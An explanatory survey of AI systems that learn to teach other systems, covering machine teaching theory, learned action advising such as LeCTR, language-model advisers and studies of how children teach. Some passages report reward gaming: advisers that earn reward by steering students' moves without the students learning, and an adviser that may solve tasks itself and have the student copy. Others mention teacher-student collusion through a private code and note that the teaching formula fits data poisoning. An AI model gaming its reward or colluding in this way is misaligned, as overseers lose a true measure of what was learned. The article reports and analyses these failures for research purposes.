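# Learning to teach: AI systems that decide when and what another system learns

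## What it means for a system to learn to teach

In artificial intelligence, a teacher is a system that chooses its outputs for their effect on what another system, the student, can do or tends to do. These outputs may be training examples, advice, written explanations or exercises. For much of the field's history, designers chose them using handwritten rules, such as starting with easy examples and moving on to hard ones. A system learns to teach when it instead acquires the rule through training, based on what happened to the students it taught before. The learned rule is the system's teaching policy, and the change this policy causes in a student's performance is the student's learning progress.

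Teaching a task is a different ability from doing it or knowing how to do it. *Teaching the Harness* (Liu and Wu, 2026) studies software agents, which are language models (programs trained to predict and produce text) that act through tools and have a limited number of actions. Such an agent may know how to restock an inventory and still fail because it uses up its actions looking up items one at a time. To test whether a second model could fix this, Liu and Wu had Claude-Sonnet-5 write short procedures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The student completed 75.00% of test tasks untaught, 81.04% with procedures from a teacher that had no explicit picture of it, and 86.46% when the teacher first built a profile of it and checked that profile with small diagnostic tasks. The gain from the profile ranged from 0.8 to 10 points across the four runs, so its average size is uncertain, but it is easy to see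 why a profile helps. Advice to check every intermediate result helps a student that loses track of its work but harms one that already runs out of actions by checking too much.

*TeachBench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured teaching ability by how much the student improved. A teacher model that had not seen the exam questions talked with a small student model, Qwen2.5-7B, about topics from the Chinese university entrance exam. The student answered the questions before and after the conversation. With GPT-5 as teacher, its mathematics score rose 7.10 percentage points, from 60.53% to 67.63%. With the same small model as teacher, it rose 6.01 points, so GPT-5's much greater skill at mathematics added about one point. In chemistry, the student's score fell 5.69 points after GPT-5's lessons. GPT-5 probably didn't cause most of that loss, since giving the student only a list of the topics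 lowered its score by 5.16 points, but the lessons didn't reverse it.

Tutoring benchmarks show a similar gap. In *CSTutorBench* (2026), which rates small models as tutors for beginner programmers, two general-purpose Qwen models scored 79% and 78%, while a Qwen model specialised in code scored 52%. This comparison covers only one family of models, and other differences between them may have affected the scores. In *Is your multimodal large language model a good science tutor?* (2025), the models that solved more problems often tutored better too, but some strong solvers were poor tutors. Competence in the subject seems necessary for good tutoring but not sufficient.

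### How a student changes

A student in this field is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an already trained model on new examples. A language model's behaviour can also change without any change to its weights, through its context, which is the text it receives when it answers, such as instructions, worked examples and the conversation so far. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a few demonstrations in the context can be enough for a model to handle a new kind of problem. The effect lasts only while the text is supplied. A student whose weights never change is called frozen, and the students in Liu and Wu's work and in *TeachBench* were both frozen.

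Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. The evidence is mixed on the usual expectation that a stronger teacher produces a better student. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), small students tended to learn better from small teachers, and large students from large ones. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), which covers the first and longest phase of a language model's training, teachers weaker than the student still improved it, and making a teacher bigger or training it for longer sometimes made the student worse. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), by contrast, when two teachers differed a lot in performance, the benefits of the stronger one generally outweighed any mismatch with the student. Together, these results suggest that the stronger teacher is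 the better choice when the difference is large, but that strength is a poor guide when the difference is small. In ordinary distillation, an engineer collects the teacher model's normal outputs and the teacher decides nothing, so distillation can deliver teaching to a student but does not by itself involve a teaching policy.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and researchers use it for both students and teachers. An agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns situations into actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Giving up a chess piece may bring no immediate reward but still have a high value because it leads to a win. Sigaud, Akakzia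 and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, stress that the reward fully determines what such an agent learns to do, and that a human designer normally supplies it. A teacher trained this way will therefore learn to teach in whatever way increases its reward.

### The ideal teacher

Before researchers trained systems to teach, theorists asked what the best possible teacher would do. They call the problem machine teaching. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, state it as one optimisation problem wrapped around another:

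> choose D to minimise Risk(θ̂) + η × Cost(D), where θ̂ = A(D)

D is the set of examples that the teacher shows. A is the student's learning algorithm, and θ̂ is what it produces from D. Risk measures how far θ̂ lies from the target, θ\*. Cost usually counts the examples, and η sets the weight given to cost. The teacher cannot give the student θ\* directly, so it can only pick data that will lead the student's algorithm there. The formula applies equally well to an attacker who poisons a spam filter's training data, since it does not require the teacher to have good intentions.

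A simple case gives an idea of how many examples a teacher can save a student. A rule answers "no" for the whole numbers from 1 up to a certain point and "yes" for the rest up to 100. The student has to find that point, and it keeps every rule that agrees with the examples so far. Suppose 62 is the last "no" and 63 the first "yes". If the examples are numbers drawn at random, with repeats allowed, and given with their correct answers, the student cannot be certain until it has seen both 62 and 63, which takes 150 draws on average. After ten draws, it typically still has about eighteen rules to choose between.

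A student that can ask questions does far better. It asks about the number 50 and gets "no", then asks about 75 and gets "yes", cutting the range roughly in half each time. Seven questions are always enough, because there are 101 possible rules and seven yes-or-no answers can tell 128 apart. A teacher who knows the answer needs only two examples, 62 labeled "no" and 63 labeled "yes", because every other rule contradicts one of them. The teacher's advantage grows with the precision required. To locate a split point between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, Zhu and colleagues estimate that a student needs around 1,000 random examples or around 10 questions, while a teacher still needs only 2 examples.

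The teaching dimension of a rule is the size of the smallest set of examples that leaves the student with that rule and no other. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, work through a similar case with the numbers 1 to 10 and point out that the rules at the two ends need fewer examples. In the version with 100 numbers, the single example "100 is no" is enough to teach the rule that every number is a "no". The teaching dimension of a class of rules is the largest teaching dimension of any rule in it, which here is 2.

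A teacher and student could cheat by agreeing beforehand that showing the number 63 means "the split is at 63". A single example would then be enough, whatever its label. Theorists call this collusion and try to exclude it, because the student would be reading a private code instead of learning from the example. Zhu and colleagues note that the field has no generally accepted definition of the boundary between teaching and collusion.

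### What the ideal teacher has to know

The two-example lesson makes the strong assumption that the teacher knows both the target and the student's learning algorithm. It is easier to accept that the teacher knows the target, since a geologist who can tell igneous from sedimentary rock still needs well-chosen samples to teach a class to do the same. Knowledge of the algorithm is harder to assume, and if the teacher is wrong about it, the lesson fails.

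Suppose the student has to learn the multiplier θ in the equation y = θx, and the correct value is 1. A student that simply fits its data learns this from one accurate example, x = 1 and y = 1. Many learning algorithms, however, pull their estimates towards zero to limit the influence of a few data points. If λ is the strength of the pull, such a student estimates θ as xy / (x² + λ) from one example. With λ = 1, the accurate example gives an estimate of one half. A teacher who knows that λ = 1 can instead show x = 1 and y = 2, which is false for the target but brings the estimate to exactly 1. But if λ is actually 2, the same example gives an estimate of two thirds.

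In practice the teacher often has only partial knowledge of the student. Zhu and colleagues describe a teacher that gives a few examples, asks the student for a prediction, and revises its estimate of λ from the reply. The diagnostic tasks in Liu and Wu's experiment serve the same purpose for a language model. In the extreme case, the student is a black box, and the teacher can only try different data and see how well the student does afterwards.

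Students can also make reasoning errors. The student in the number example discards every rule that conflicts with the evidence, so one mistake in checking may make it discard the right rule permanently. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026), in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, rework the theory for students that make such mistakes, including language models. Suppose the teacher wants to convey "numbers ending in 7" and rule out "prime numbers". The example "27 is in" should work because 27 is not prime, but a student that mistakes 27 for a prime one time in ten will sometimes keep the wrong rule. The example "13 is out" is safer if the student misjudges 13 only one time in a hundred.

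To see whether this matters for real models, Telle and colleagues measured how often GPT-5-nano made mistakes on simple divisibility checks, then gave it a number and asked which of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 divides it. When they picked numbers on which the model's checks were reliable, it answered wrongly less than 10% of the time, and often never. When they picked numbers without regard to the checks, the error rate could exceed 50%, and in some cases reached 100%. They chose a weak model because stronger ones make almost no mistakes on this task. Even so, the general lesson for a teacher is that the example that is best in theory can be a poor one for a particular student.

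### A teacher that learns from its students

In *Learning to Teach*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2018) proposed an early alternative to machine teaching. They objected that machine teaching presupposes a finished target model, which someone training a new model doesn't have. Their teacher is a small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, that learns from experience which data help the student. In principle, it could choose the student's training data, loss function (the measure of error that the student tries to reduce) and range of possible models, but the experiments cover only the data.

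Training examples arrive in random batches, and the teacher keeps or discards each one based on some of the example's features, some measures of the student's progress, and how badly the student currently does on that example. The teacher receives one reward, at the end. If the student first passes a set accuracy on separate test data at step t, out of a maximum of T steps, the reward is −log(t/T). This is 0 if the student passes only at the last step and about 2.3 if it passes in a tenth of the time.

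On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a student with a trained teacher reached 96% accuracy on roughly 45% of the data that an untaught student needed. On IMDB film reviews, where Fan and colleagues rewarded final accuracy instead of speed, the gain was modest, with the student reaching 89.46% with a teacher and 88.54% without one. More strikingly, a teacher trained with a simple network on digits also sped up a much deeper network learning to classify photographs. The teachers learned different strategies for different subjects. For film reviews they moved from easy examples to hard ones, as a human designer might have prescribed. For images they increasingly discarded easy examples, so a hand-written rule that always starts with easy material would have been wrong there.

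Fan and colleagues used what can be called a grounded reward, one computed from the student's measured improvement on the real task. Grounded rewards take a lot of work to obtain, because each one requires training and testing a student. A proxy reward takes less work. It is computed from something that usually accompanies learning, such as the student getting exercises right half the time, so a teacher can earn it even when the student learns nothing.

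### When, what and how

A teaching policy has to determine when, what and how to teach, and most systems learn only part of that policy.

Deciding when to teach includes deciding when to stop. In *Guide, Then Let Go* (2026), a student model learns partly from its own rewards and partly from a teacher model's guidance. The weight on the guidance depends on how far the student lags behind, and it falls to zero as the student catches up. From then on, the student trains alone. The teachers in *TeachBench* had to judge when the student had mastered a topic and when the lesson was over. Some never ended the lesson and kept trading acknowledgements with the student, so Li and colleagues capped each lesson at 30 turns.

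A student's success can depend entirely on what it is taught. One of Liu and Wu's teachers gave a small student, Qwen3-8B, a reasonable plan for restocking, which was to list the items, inspect each one, and top up those that were low. The student completed none of the inventory tasks with this plan. Another teacher, which had studied this student, told it to fetch all the stock levels in one query, and the student completed 91.67% of the tasks.

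The intuitive choice of how to teach can also be wrong. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 practice problems to use in its mathematics lessons, the student's gain shrank from 7.10 points to 4.06. The conversations had shifted toward correcting mistakes on particular problems and away from general ideas.

### Who sets the goal

Teachers also differ in how much of the purpose they decide. The final teaching goal is what the teaching is for, such as a higher score on a set of hard problems. An intermediate teaching goal is something the teacher decides to teach next to help reach the final goal.

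A teacher has the least freedom when someone else has fixed the goal and it chooses only how to help the student reach it. Fan and colleagues' teacher, for example, filters data to bring the student to a given accuracy. A teacher with more freedom also chooses intermediate goals. *AgentTutor* (2026), a tutoring system built from several language models, splits a curriculum it is given into sub-goals and uses questions to assess the learner along the way. A teacher would have the most freedom if it chose the final goal, which is what the student should become able to do. This matters for oversight because a person who has fixed the final goal can test the student against it, however unusual the teaching. If the teacher picks the final goal, no such test exists until someone else decides what would count as a good result.

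Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the word autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that generate their own goals and learn to reach them. They define a goal as a compact representation of what the agent should bring about, together with a function that measures progress towards it. In ordinary reinforcement learning with several goals, an engineer supplies both. An autotelic agent comes up with the goal "red block on green block" by itself and rewards itself when the red block is in place.

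A teachable agent is one whose learning a tutor can influence. Sigaud and colleagues want agents that choose their own goals but whose choice still benefits from natural teaching. They argue that an agent that followed only its own goals would be useless and perhaps dangerous. Their model is guided play, in which a child explores freely and an adult occasionally steps in to make the exploration more fruitful. They describe good tutors in some detail, but only to work out what a learner must be able to respond to, and they state that designing an artificial tutor is not their aim.

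The rest of this literature also treats goals as guides to an agent's own actions. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) describes them as internal representations of desired states of the environment that guide what the agent does. In *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), two autotelic agents share a world. The leader picks a goal, and messages between the agents help to coordinate their choices, but these goals are still for acting rather than teaching.

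A teacher with goals of its own is therefore a further step. Its goals would have to describe a student ("it can divide fractions unaided") instead of an arrangement of blocks, and it would have to test the student each time it measured progress. The teacher would also have to reach its goals through the student's learning algorithm, and it may have only partial information about that algorithm.

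## Two agents that learn when to advise each other

Action advising is one simple way to teach a reinforcement learner. The teacher suggests an action for the student's current situation, and the student takes it and learns from the result as it would from an action of its own. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that this can work between very different agents, even a program and a person, because both can understand a suggested action. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the usual set-up to Lisa Torrey and Matthew Taylor, whose teacher was available on demand to a novice of the same kind. The teacher can usually give only a fixed number of suggestions, called its budget, so it has to decide when to give them.

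### Advice by rule

Most early teachers chose their moments by hand-written rules. Early advising spends the whole budget at the start. Importance advising saves it for situations where the choice of action makes a large difference, which it measures as

> I(s, â) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − Q(s, â)

Q(s, a) is the value the teacher gives to action a in situation s, and â is the action the student intends to take. The teacher advises when I reaches a set threshold.

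Suppose the game is Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. The teacher values going left at 900 points, up at 880 and right at 300, and the threshold is 200. If the student intends to go up, the importance is only 20, so the teacher saves its advice. If the student intends to go right, the importance is 600, so the teacher tells it to go left. A teacher that cannot see the student's intention assumes the student will take the worst action. It calculates an importance of 600 in both cases, and wastes advice when the student intends to go up, which is nearly as good as going left.

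Other rules let the student decide when to ask for advice, and two of them sound reasonable even though they are opposites. One has the student ask when its own values for the available actions are far apart, and the other when they are close together.

Someone has to tune these thresholds for each student. Fachantidis and colleagues wanted the teacher to learn when to advise instead, so their method, Q-Teaching, turns the importance formula into a reward. Each time the teacher advises, it gets a reward equal to the difference in value between its best action and the student's, and it gets nothing when it holds back. The teacher then learns by reinforcement where in the game its limited advice brings the most reward.

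In Pac-Man, a weak student averaged 1,485 points over its training without advice, 2,027 with importance advising and 2,048 with Q-Teaching, when neither teacher knew what the student intended. For a stronger student, the best method was a tuned rule that corrected only important mistakes. It averaged 3,430 points, compared with 3,235 for Q-Teaching and 3,080 without advice. Learning when to advise therefore saved the work of tuning but did not clearly improve on a well-tuned rule.

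In the same experiments, Fachantidis and colleagues trained six players in different ways and had each advise a range of students on every fourth move. The weakest player, which averaged 2,493 points when playing alone compared with 3,634 for the strongest, was one of the two best teachers and helped every type of student. A likely reason is that an expert's best move may pay off only if expert moves follow it, whereas a student goes back to choosing its own moves after each piece of advice. The two best teachers were also the two most consistent players.

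Q-Teaching keeps much of the teaching setup fixed. The teacher already plays well, it always suggests the move it rates highest, and its reward is a proxy based on its own estimates.

### Two novices

*Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced LeCTR (Learning to Coordinate and Teach Reinforcement), a method in which two agents learn a joint task from scratch and advise each other as they go, with no expert to teach them. Each agent has a task policy that chooses its actions, a student policy that decides whether to ask for advice, and a teacher policy that decides whether to answer and what advice to give.

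In Hallway, one of the test games, two agents move left or right along 17 cells. Each sees only its own position, and they earn a reward of 1 when they reach opposite goals. Suppose the first agent's task policy picks "left". Its student policy uses the agent's position and current values for "left" and "right" to decide whether to ask for advice. If it asks, the second agent's teacher policy receives that position and those values, along with the second agent's own values for the two moves in that position. The teacher policy then outputs "left", "right" or "no advice". If it advises a move, the first agent makes that move instead and updates its task policy from what happens. The second agent can ask the first for advice in the same way at the same time.

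The two sets of values summarize what each agent knows. Omidshafiei and colleagues chose them because an agent's full weights may be too numerous to learn from, and the agents' owners may not want to share those weights. The teacher policy can also recommend a move that the teacher would not make itself, such as sending a partner to explore or to the opposite end of the hallway.

Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the agents learn the task from scratch while using their current advising policies. This takes 50 to 150 rounds of learning, depending on the game. In the second, the algorithm updates the advising policies according to how the advice affected learning. The agents then lose what they know about the task and start again with slightly better advising policies, so these policies are trained over many attempts to learn the task from scratch.

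Advice requires one agent to ask and its partner to answer, so both receive the same reward. Training then adds the rewards for advice in both directions and uses the total for all the advising policies, which gives each agent an incentive to improve the other's progress.

### What to reward

The obvious reward for advice is whatever the student earns in the task by following it. Omidshafiei and colleagues tried this in their smallest game, Repeated, in which two agents choose between two actions five times and receive a payoff that depends on both choices. The teachers learned to advise the best action every time. The agents' returns rose steadily as the teachers improved, so the teaching appeared to work from the returns alone.

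Omidshafiei and colleagues then used the trained advisers to train new task policies, which performed badly when tested without advice. The advisers had earned their reward by directing their students' moves, and that reward did not depend on whether the students learned. Omidshafiei and colleagues blame the lack of exploratory advice. A student that only makes the best move never learns what the other moves are worth, so it has little basis for choosing between moves when the advice stops. Language-model tutors can fail in the same way when they are rewarded for the student's correct answers during the lesson.

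A better reward has to track what the student has learned. Omidshafiei and colleagues tried six ways to estimate this, and the table lists them with the final value the agents reached in each game. Room is a larger version of Hallway, with a grid of 17 by 5 cells and four possible moves. Later rewards count for less, so a higher value in Hallway and Room means the agents reached their goals more often or sooner.

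| What earns the teacher a reward | Repeated | Hallway | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the team's measured performance | 4.16 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Importance of the advice, as in Q-Teaching | 4.52 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Fall in the student's prediction error | 3.36 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Fall in the student's loss | 3.88 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Size of the change in the student's policy | 4.41 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Student's own value estimate passes a threshold | 4.52 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
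| *No teaching* | 2.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| *Best hand-written rule* | 2.49 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The final version of LeCTR uses the threshold reward, which gives the teacher 1 if the student's estimated return from its best available action is now above a set amount, and 0 otherwise. With this reward, LeCTR beat both independent learning and the best rule in all three games. The agents also learned faster. The area under the learning curve, which is larger when performance improves early, rose from 272 to 443 in Repeated, from 36 to 71 in Hallway and from 22 to 79 in Room. Omidshafiei and colleagues switched the advice off whenever they measured this curve, so the gain reflects what the students had learned.

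Much of the benefit seems to be that agents learn more reliably. Untaught agents in Repeated averaged 2.75, with a standard deviation of 2.12 between runs. This is roughly what we would expect if a little over half the runs reached 4.52 and the rest got stuck at 0.45, the score of the worst rules. With LeCTR, practically every run reached 4.52.

The hand-written rules did badly even though Omidshafiei and colleagues gave them expert-level teachers. Four of the eight rules scored 0.45 in Repeated. Their teachers recommended the action that was best for themselves, but in a game that requires coordination the partner may need to do something else. Rules that triggered advice very often scored zero in Hallway and Room. Another version of Room rotated one agent's controls, so the command for "up" moved it in a different direction. Importance advising also scored zero there because the teacher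 kept recommending its own commands, while LeCTR learned the best advice for every rotation tested.

Trained advisers also kept some of their usefulness on new tasks. Omidshafiei and colleagues froze a pair of advising policies from one version of Room and used them in mirrored versions that the policies had not been trained on. The area under the learning curve was 68 with the old advisers and 24 without any. However, the new tasks were similar to the old one, and the results varied a lot between runs.

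The advisers changed their behaviour when advice carried a penalty. With no penalty in Hallway, each agent told the other to go the opposite way. When each piece of advice reduced the reward by 0.5, the penalties for two-way advice cancelled out the reward it earned, and the agents settled into different roles that nobody had assigned. One led and told its partner to go the opposite way to itself, and the other mostly gave no advice.

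### How far the result goes

LeCTR's success depends heavily on the choice of reward. The five rewards not chosen for the final version all left the agents worse off than no teaching in Hallway, and four of them did in Room. Omidshafiei and colleagues chose the final version from six candidates using the same games they report, which inflates its results somewhat, but the margins in Hallway and Repeated are too large and consistent for this to explain them.

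Another odd result is that the grounded reward, in the first row of the table, did worst of all in Room. Omidshafiei and colleagues call it perhaps the most intuitive choice, but it varied so much that it sometimes destabilised training, and it required replaying the game after every piece of advice. The winning reward is a proxy based on the student's own estimate of how well it will do, so a student that had become overconfident would earn its teacher the same reward as one that had learned. Omidshafiei and colleagues suspect that the threshold helped by filtering out noise, and note that Fan and colleagues' threshold reward for data selection had also worked well. The counterexample rules out one bad reward, but LeCTR does not establish that the most faithful measure of learning makes the best reward.

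The agents and tasks were tiny, and there were never more than two agents. In the Repeated game, the task policy was a table of values. In the other games, it was a simple approximation that divides the grid into overlapping tiles. Students this small avoid a difficulty that turned out to be serious for larger ones.

### Which advice caused the learning?

LeCTR's students update their policies after every move, using only that move. If a student improves right after following advice, the advice probably caused the improvement. Students that use deep neural networks usually train on random samples from thousands of stored experiences instead, because training on only the latest experience is unstable. A change in such a student therefore reflects a mixture of old and new advice, and the teacher may be rewarded for advice it gave much earlier.

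Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured this damage in *Learning Hierarchical Teaching Policies for Cooperative Agents*. Two simulated agents had to push boxes that moved only when both pushed together. Scores were negative, and those nearer zero were better. With one box, deep agents scored −10.24 without teaching and −12.10 with LeCTR. With two boxes, they scored −31.55 without teaching and −38.87 with LeCTR. LeCTR assumes that students learn only from their latest experience. Imposing that restriction restored the link between advice and its effect, but the students learned much worse, and scores fell to −16.77 with one box and −60.23 with two.

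To credit the teacher for its advice, Kim and colleagues used temporary copies of the students. After the teacher has advised for a whole episode, the algorithm copies the students, trains the copies on the experiences from that episode alone, and lets them practise without advice. The teacher's reward is the score that the copies achieve. Older advice can affect the difference between one set of copies and the next only through what the students already knew. The teacher also cannot raise its reward by playing the game for its students, because it gives the copies no advice while they are being scored. They checked this reward against a separate measure of learning, the distance between the students' actions and those of a trained expert, and found a correlation of 0.946.

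Kim and colleagues also changed the content of the advice. Their teachers suggested a place to head for over the next five steps, which suits tasks where the agents achieve nothing until both have reached the box. The agents themselves also worked with such sub-goals, which accounts for a large part of the improvement over LeCTR, so the fair comparison is with the same agents untaught. Teaching raised the area under their learning curve from 427 to 458 with one box (about 7%) and from 4,288 to 5,032 with two (about 17%). The best hand-written rule reached 433 and 4,691. These gains already allow for the copies' practice, which was counted as part of the training time. However, one agent in the one-box task already knew how to push the box, and each agent in the two-box task already knew how to handle one of the boxes.

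*Reinforcement Teaching* (Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same credit problem for a more general kind of teacher, one that adjusts the conditions under which a student learns, such as where the student starts in a maze. A basic reward for such a teacher is −1 for every step until the student reaches a target level, so the total reward is higher when the student learns faster. This reward gives little information about which of the teacher's choices helped. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore added to it the change in the student's performance after each choice, m(θ′) − m(θ), where m is the student's score and θ and θ′ are its weights before and after.

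Over the whole of training, these changes add up to the final score minus the starting score. Adding them to the teacher's reward therefore doesn't alter which teaching policy is best, but the teacher finds out much sooner whether a choice was good. The area under the student's learning curve rose from 20.25 to 26.54 in a maze of four rooms, and from 16.52 to 34.55 in a simulated reaching task.

The teacher in this work learned about its student from a sample of the student's inputs and outputs. When it received the student's weights instead, the result in the maze fell to 2.12, because the weights contain all the information about the student but in a form that is hard to learn from. In another experiment, a teacher that controlled the size of a student's learning steps beat the best fixed size on two simple image collections but lost to it on a harder one, CIFAR-10.

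Rewarding the teacher for measured improvement worked for Lewandowski and colleagues but failed in LeCTR, possibly because each measurement in LeCTR covered less learning. LeCTR tried to detect the effect of a single move, which is small and hard to distinguish from noise, whereas a new starting position can shape a longer stretch of practice. Kim and colleagues' teachers also received credit for a full episode of advice at a time.

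### Advising since 2025

Recent work on agents that learn while they receive advice has mostly gone back to fixed rules about when to give it. In *CCKS*, Zu, Lv and colleagues (2026) studied teams in the strategy game StarCraft II and in simulated football. An agent shares its knowledge only if it has met the situation before and is at least as certain about it as the agent that asked. The way the student treats the advice is new. It gives more weight to teachers that have a similar picture of the game, and it still chooses its own actions, but draws again if it picks one that its teachers rate among the worst. Zu and colleagues found that marking a moderate number of actions as "worst" helped, but that marking more sped up early learning and lowered final performance, because the students explored less. This is a milder form of the failure in LeCTR's counterexample.

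*Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) reports a similar gap between advised and unadvised performance. An agent controlling a simulated walker with incomplete information earned about 2,500 points per episode with guidance from another network and about 1,400 acting alone. In the main experiments, the experimenters set how often the adviser spoke and how often it was right. *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025) uses similar settings to study how a student should choose among several teachers, a question LeCTR left open. In one experiment, the student consults whichever teacher has the best record of past rewards, and wrong advice is always the worst possible action.

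Learned advice has moved to language models, where the student is usually frozen, which makes credit far easier to assign. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) has the same student answer the same input with and without advice. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, stop a student partway through a task, generate 16 pieces of advice, and let the student finish the task after each one. Advice that leads to success more often than the alternatives earns a higher reward. Such comparisons were harder in LeCTR, because its students changed with every move.

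The small adviser that Polezhaev and colleagues trained this way raised a student's success rate from 21.56% to 46.88% on questions that require several facts. With the same adviser before training, the student reached only 23.25%. The student decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per task. The adviser trained with one small student also helped larger models, raising Kimi K3's success rate, for example, from 38.56% to 51.00%.

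The adviser can instead decide when to give advice. In *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a small model chooses before each of the student's turns whether to advise or abstain. A completed task often suggests several ways to improve the advice, but some would have made no difference. If a student already searches for flights correctly and fails only because it guesses a passenger number, more detailed advice about searching won't help. The adviser therefore estimates how likely the student's recorded response was with and without the advice, and learns mainly from moments where the two estimates differ greatly.

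With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the student, accuracy on a test of tool use fell from 57.8% without advice to 56.1% with an untrained adviser. Training on task results alone raised it to 61.4%. Adding corrections at randomly chosen moments gave 62.9%, and choosing the moments by their estimated effect gave 67.8%. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) describes a cruder way to control timing, in which the student takes several actions between pieces of advice. Longer gaps make training faster but weaken the adviser's influence.

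Polezhaev and colleagues reward their adviser based on the result of the task after the advice. This reward failed in LeCTR, but it can work here because they have a different goal, which is for the student to succeed with help. Their student is frozen, so it could not retain a lesson anyway. They warn that on short tasks without tools, the adviser may learn to solve the problem itself and have the student copy the answer.

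## Choosing which problems are worth explaining

Just as an action adviser with a limited budget has to choose when to advise, a teacher that explains problems has to choose which ones to explain, because explanations take time and there are usually more problems than it can cover. One approach is to teach whatever most increases the learner's expected benefit, measured as the difference between how well the learner does with the lesson and how well it would have done without it. A useful skill that the learner will soon pick up alone is therefore a poor choice. Psychologists tested this idea on children before computer scientists tried it on language models.

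### What children choose to teach

Sophie Bridgers, Julian Jara-Ettinger and Hyowon Gweon let children aged 5 to 7 explore two toys each. Some toys had an orb that lit up in different colours, and children generally found these more interesting than toys that played music. How hard a toy was to learn depended on its buttons and the combination needed to make it work. After the child had explored both toys, the experimenter said that a friend would need help with them later and asked which one the child wanted to teach.

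The experiment had six conditions, in which the toys differed in interest, difficulty or both. According to Stanford News' *Young children have intuitions of great teachers, Stanford researchers find* (2019), children preferred to teach the more interesting toy and the harder toy, as predicted by a computational model that maximises the learner's benefit. A lesson saves the friend more effort when the toy is harder, and the friend gains more from knowing how the toy works when it is more interesting.

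Carrillo, Asaba and Leonard (2026) point out in *Children Understand How Adults’ Achievement Goals Drive Actions* that children picked easier toys when choosing one to play with themselves. This counts against the simpler explanation that children just pass on whatever they like best. Two of the older children went against the general pattern and left the harder toy for their friend to work out, because they wanted the friend to have the challenge. A rule that treats effort only as a drawback cannot explain that choice, and Gweon said that the team could not yet fully explain when people see the effort of learning as a good thing.

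Choosing well also requires some idea of what the learner can already do. Carrillo and colleagues asked 40 adults to choose a picture with 1, 5 or 21 lines for a child to trace. When the aim was for a 5-year-old to get better at tracing, 68% chose the 5-line picture. When the aim was a perfect tracing, 88% chose the 1-line picture. When the aim was for a 10-year-old to improve, 68% chose the 21-line picture.

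Carrillo and colleagues then asked 40 children aged 5 and 6 to predict which of three pictures an adult would choose for a child. They expected a harder picture when the adult wanted the child to learn, and when the child was older. But when the adult wanted a child of their own age to learn, their predictions were no better than random guesses. They seemed to understand that learning requires a harder picture, but not how much harder it should be.

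### Are people born to teach?

*The cultural evolution of teaching* (Brandl, Mace and Heyes, 2023) reviews how children's teaching develops. At 18 months, infants already point to where an object is when an adult is about to look for it in the wrong place. Three-year-olds teach mainly by demonstrating, stepping in physically or giving short commands. By 5 or 6, children rely more on spoken explanations, pay more attention to what the learner has understood and adapt the lesson accordingly. They also begin to realise that a teacher acts on beliefs about what the learner knows, and that these beliefs can be wrong.

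Children also change how they judge whether their teaching worked. Three-year-olds tend to assume that a friend they taught a game has learned it, whereas 4- and 5-year-olds look at how well the friend plays. In the terms used for AI teachers, having taught the game is a proxy for learning, and how well the friend plays is closer to a grounded measure.

Researchers disagree about where the ability to teach comes from. The psychologists Strauss and Ziv see it as a natural ability that develops in a regular sequence without formal instruction. Brandl and colleagues call this the "cognitive instinct" view and argue against it. They think children learn to teach by taking part in teaching with older people, combining general-purpose abilities such as attention, learning from reward, self-control and reasoning about other minds. They predict that children who never saw anyone teach would develop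 at best a rudimentary ability to teach.

The main evidence for an instinct is the regular sequence between ages 3 and 7. But this evidence comes from studies in industrialised societies with a lot of schooling, such as France, Israel, the United States and South Korea, where children grow up around similar kinds of teaching. Brandl and colleagues point out that teaching practices, and the way children develop as teachers, vary widely between societies. They also note that an ability such as reading can be complex, specialised and automatic without being an instinct.

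Some anthropologists have argued that teaching is rare outside Western-style schooling. In *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, Hewlett and Roulette (2016) tested this claim among the Aka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa who value autonomy so highly that they avoid telling even children what to do. The researchers filmed ten infants aged 12 to 14 months for an hour each and still found several kinds of teaching, including handing an infant a knife or digging stick to try, demonstrating a task, and pointing or using the infant's name to draw attention to a skill. The sample was small because a civil war prevented them from returning to film more families.

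Part of this disagreement is about definitions. David Lancy, who considers teaching rare, uses the word to mean student-centred lessons given by dedicated adults. Hewlett and Roulette count any change in behaviour meant to improve someone else's learning. *Where innovations flourish* (2020), an overview of how hunter-gatherers learn, fits both positions because it describes a limited role for formal lessons but abundant subtler teaching. *Costly teaching contributes to the acquisition of spear hunting skill* (2022) reports that adolescents from the BaYaka, another central African group, received about 27 acts of teaching per hour while learning to hunt with spears, and that about 78% of these acts came at a cost to the teacher.

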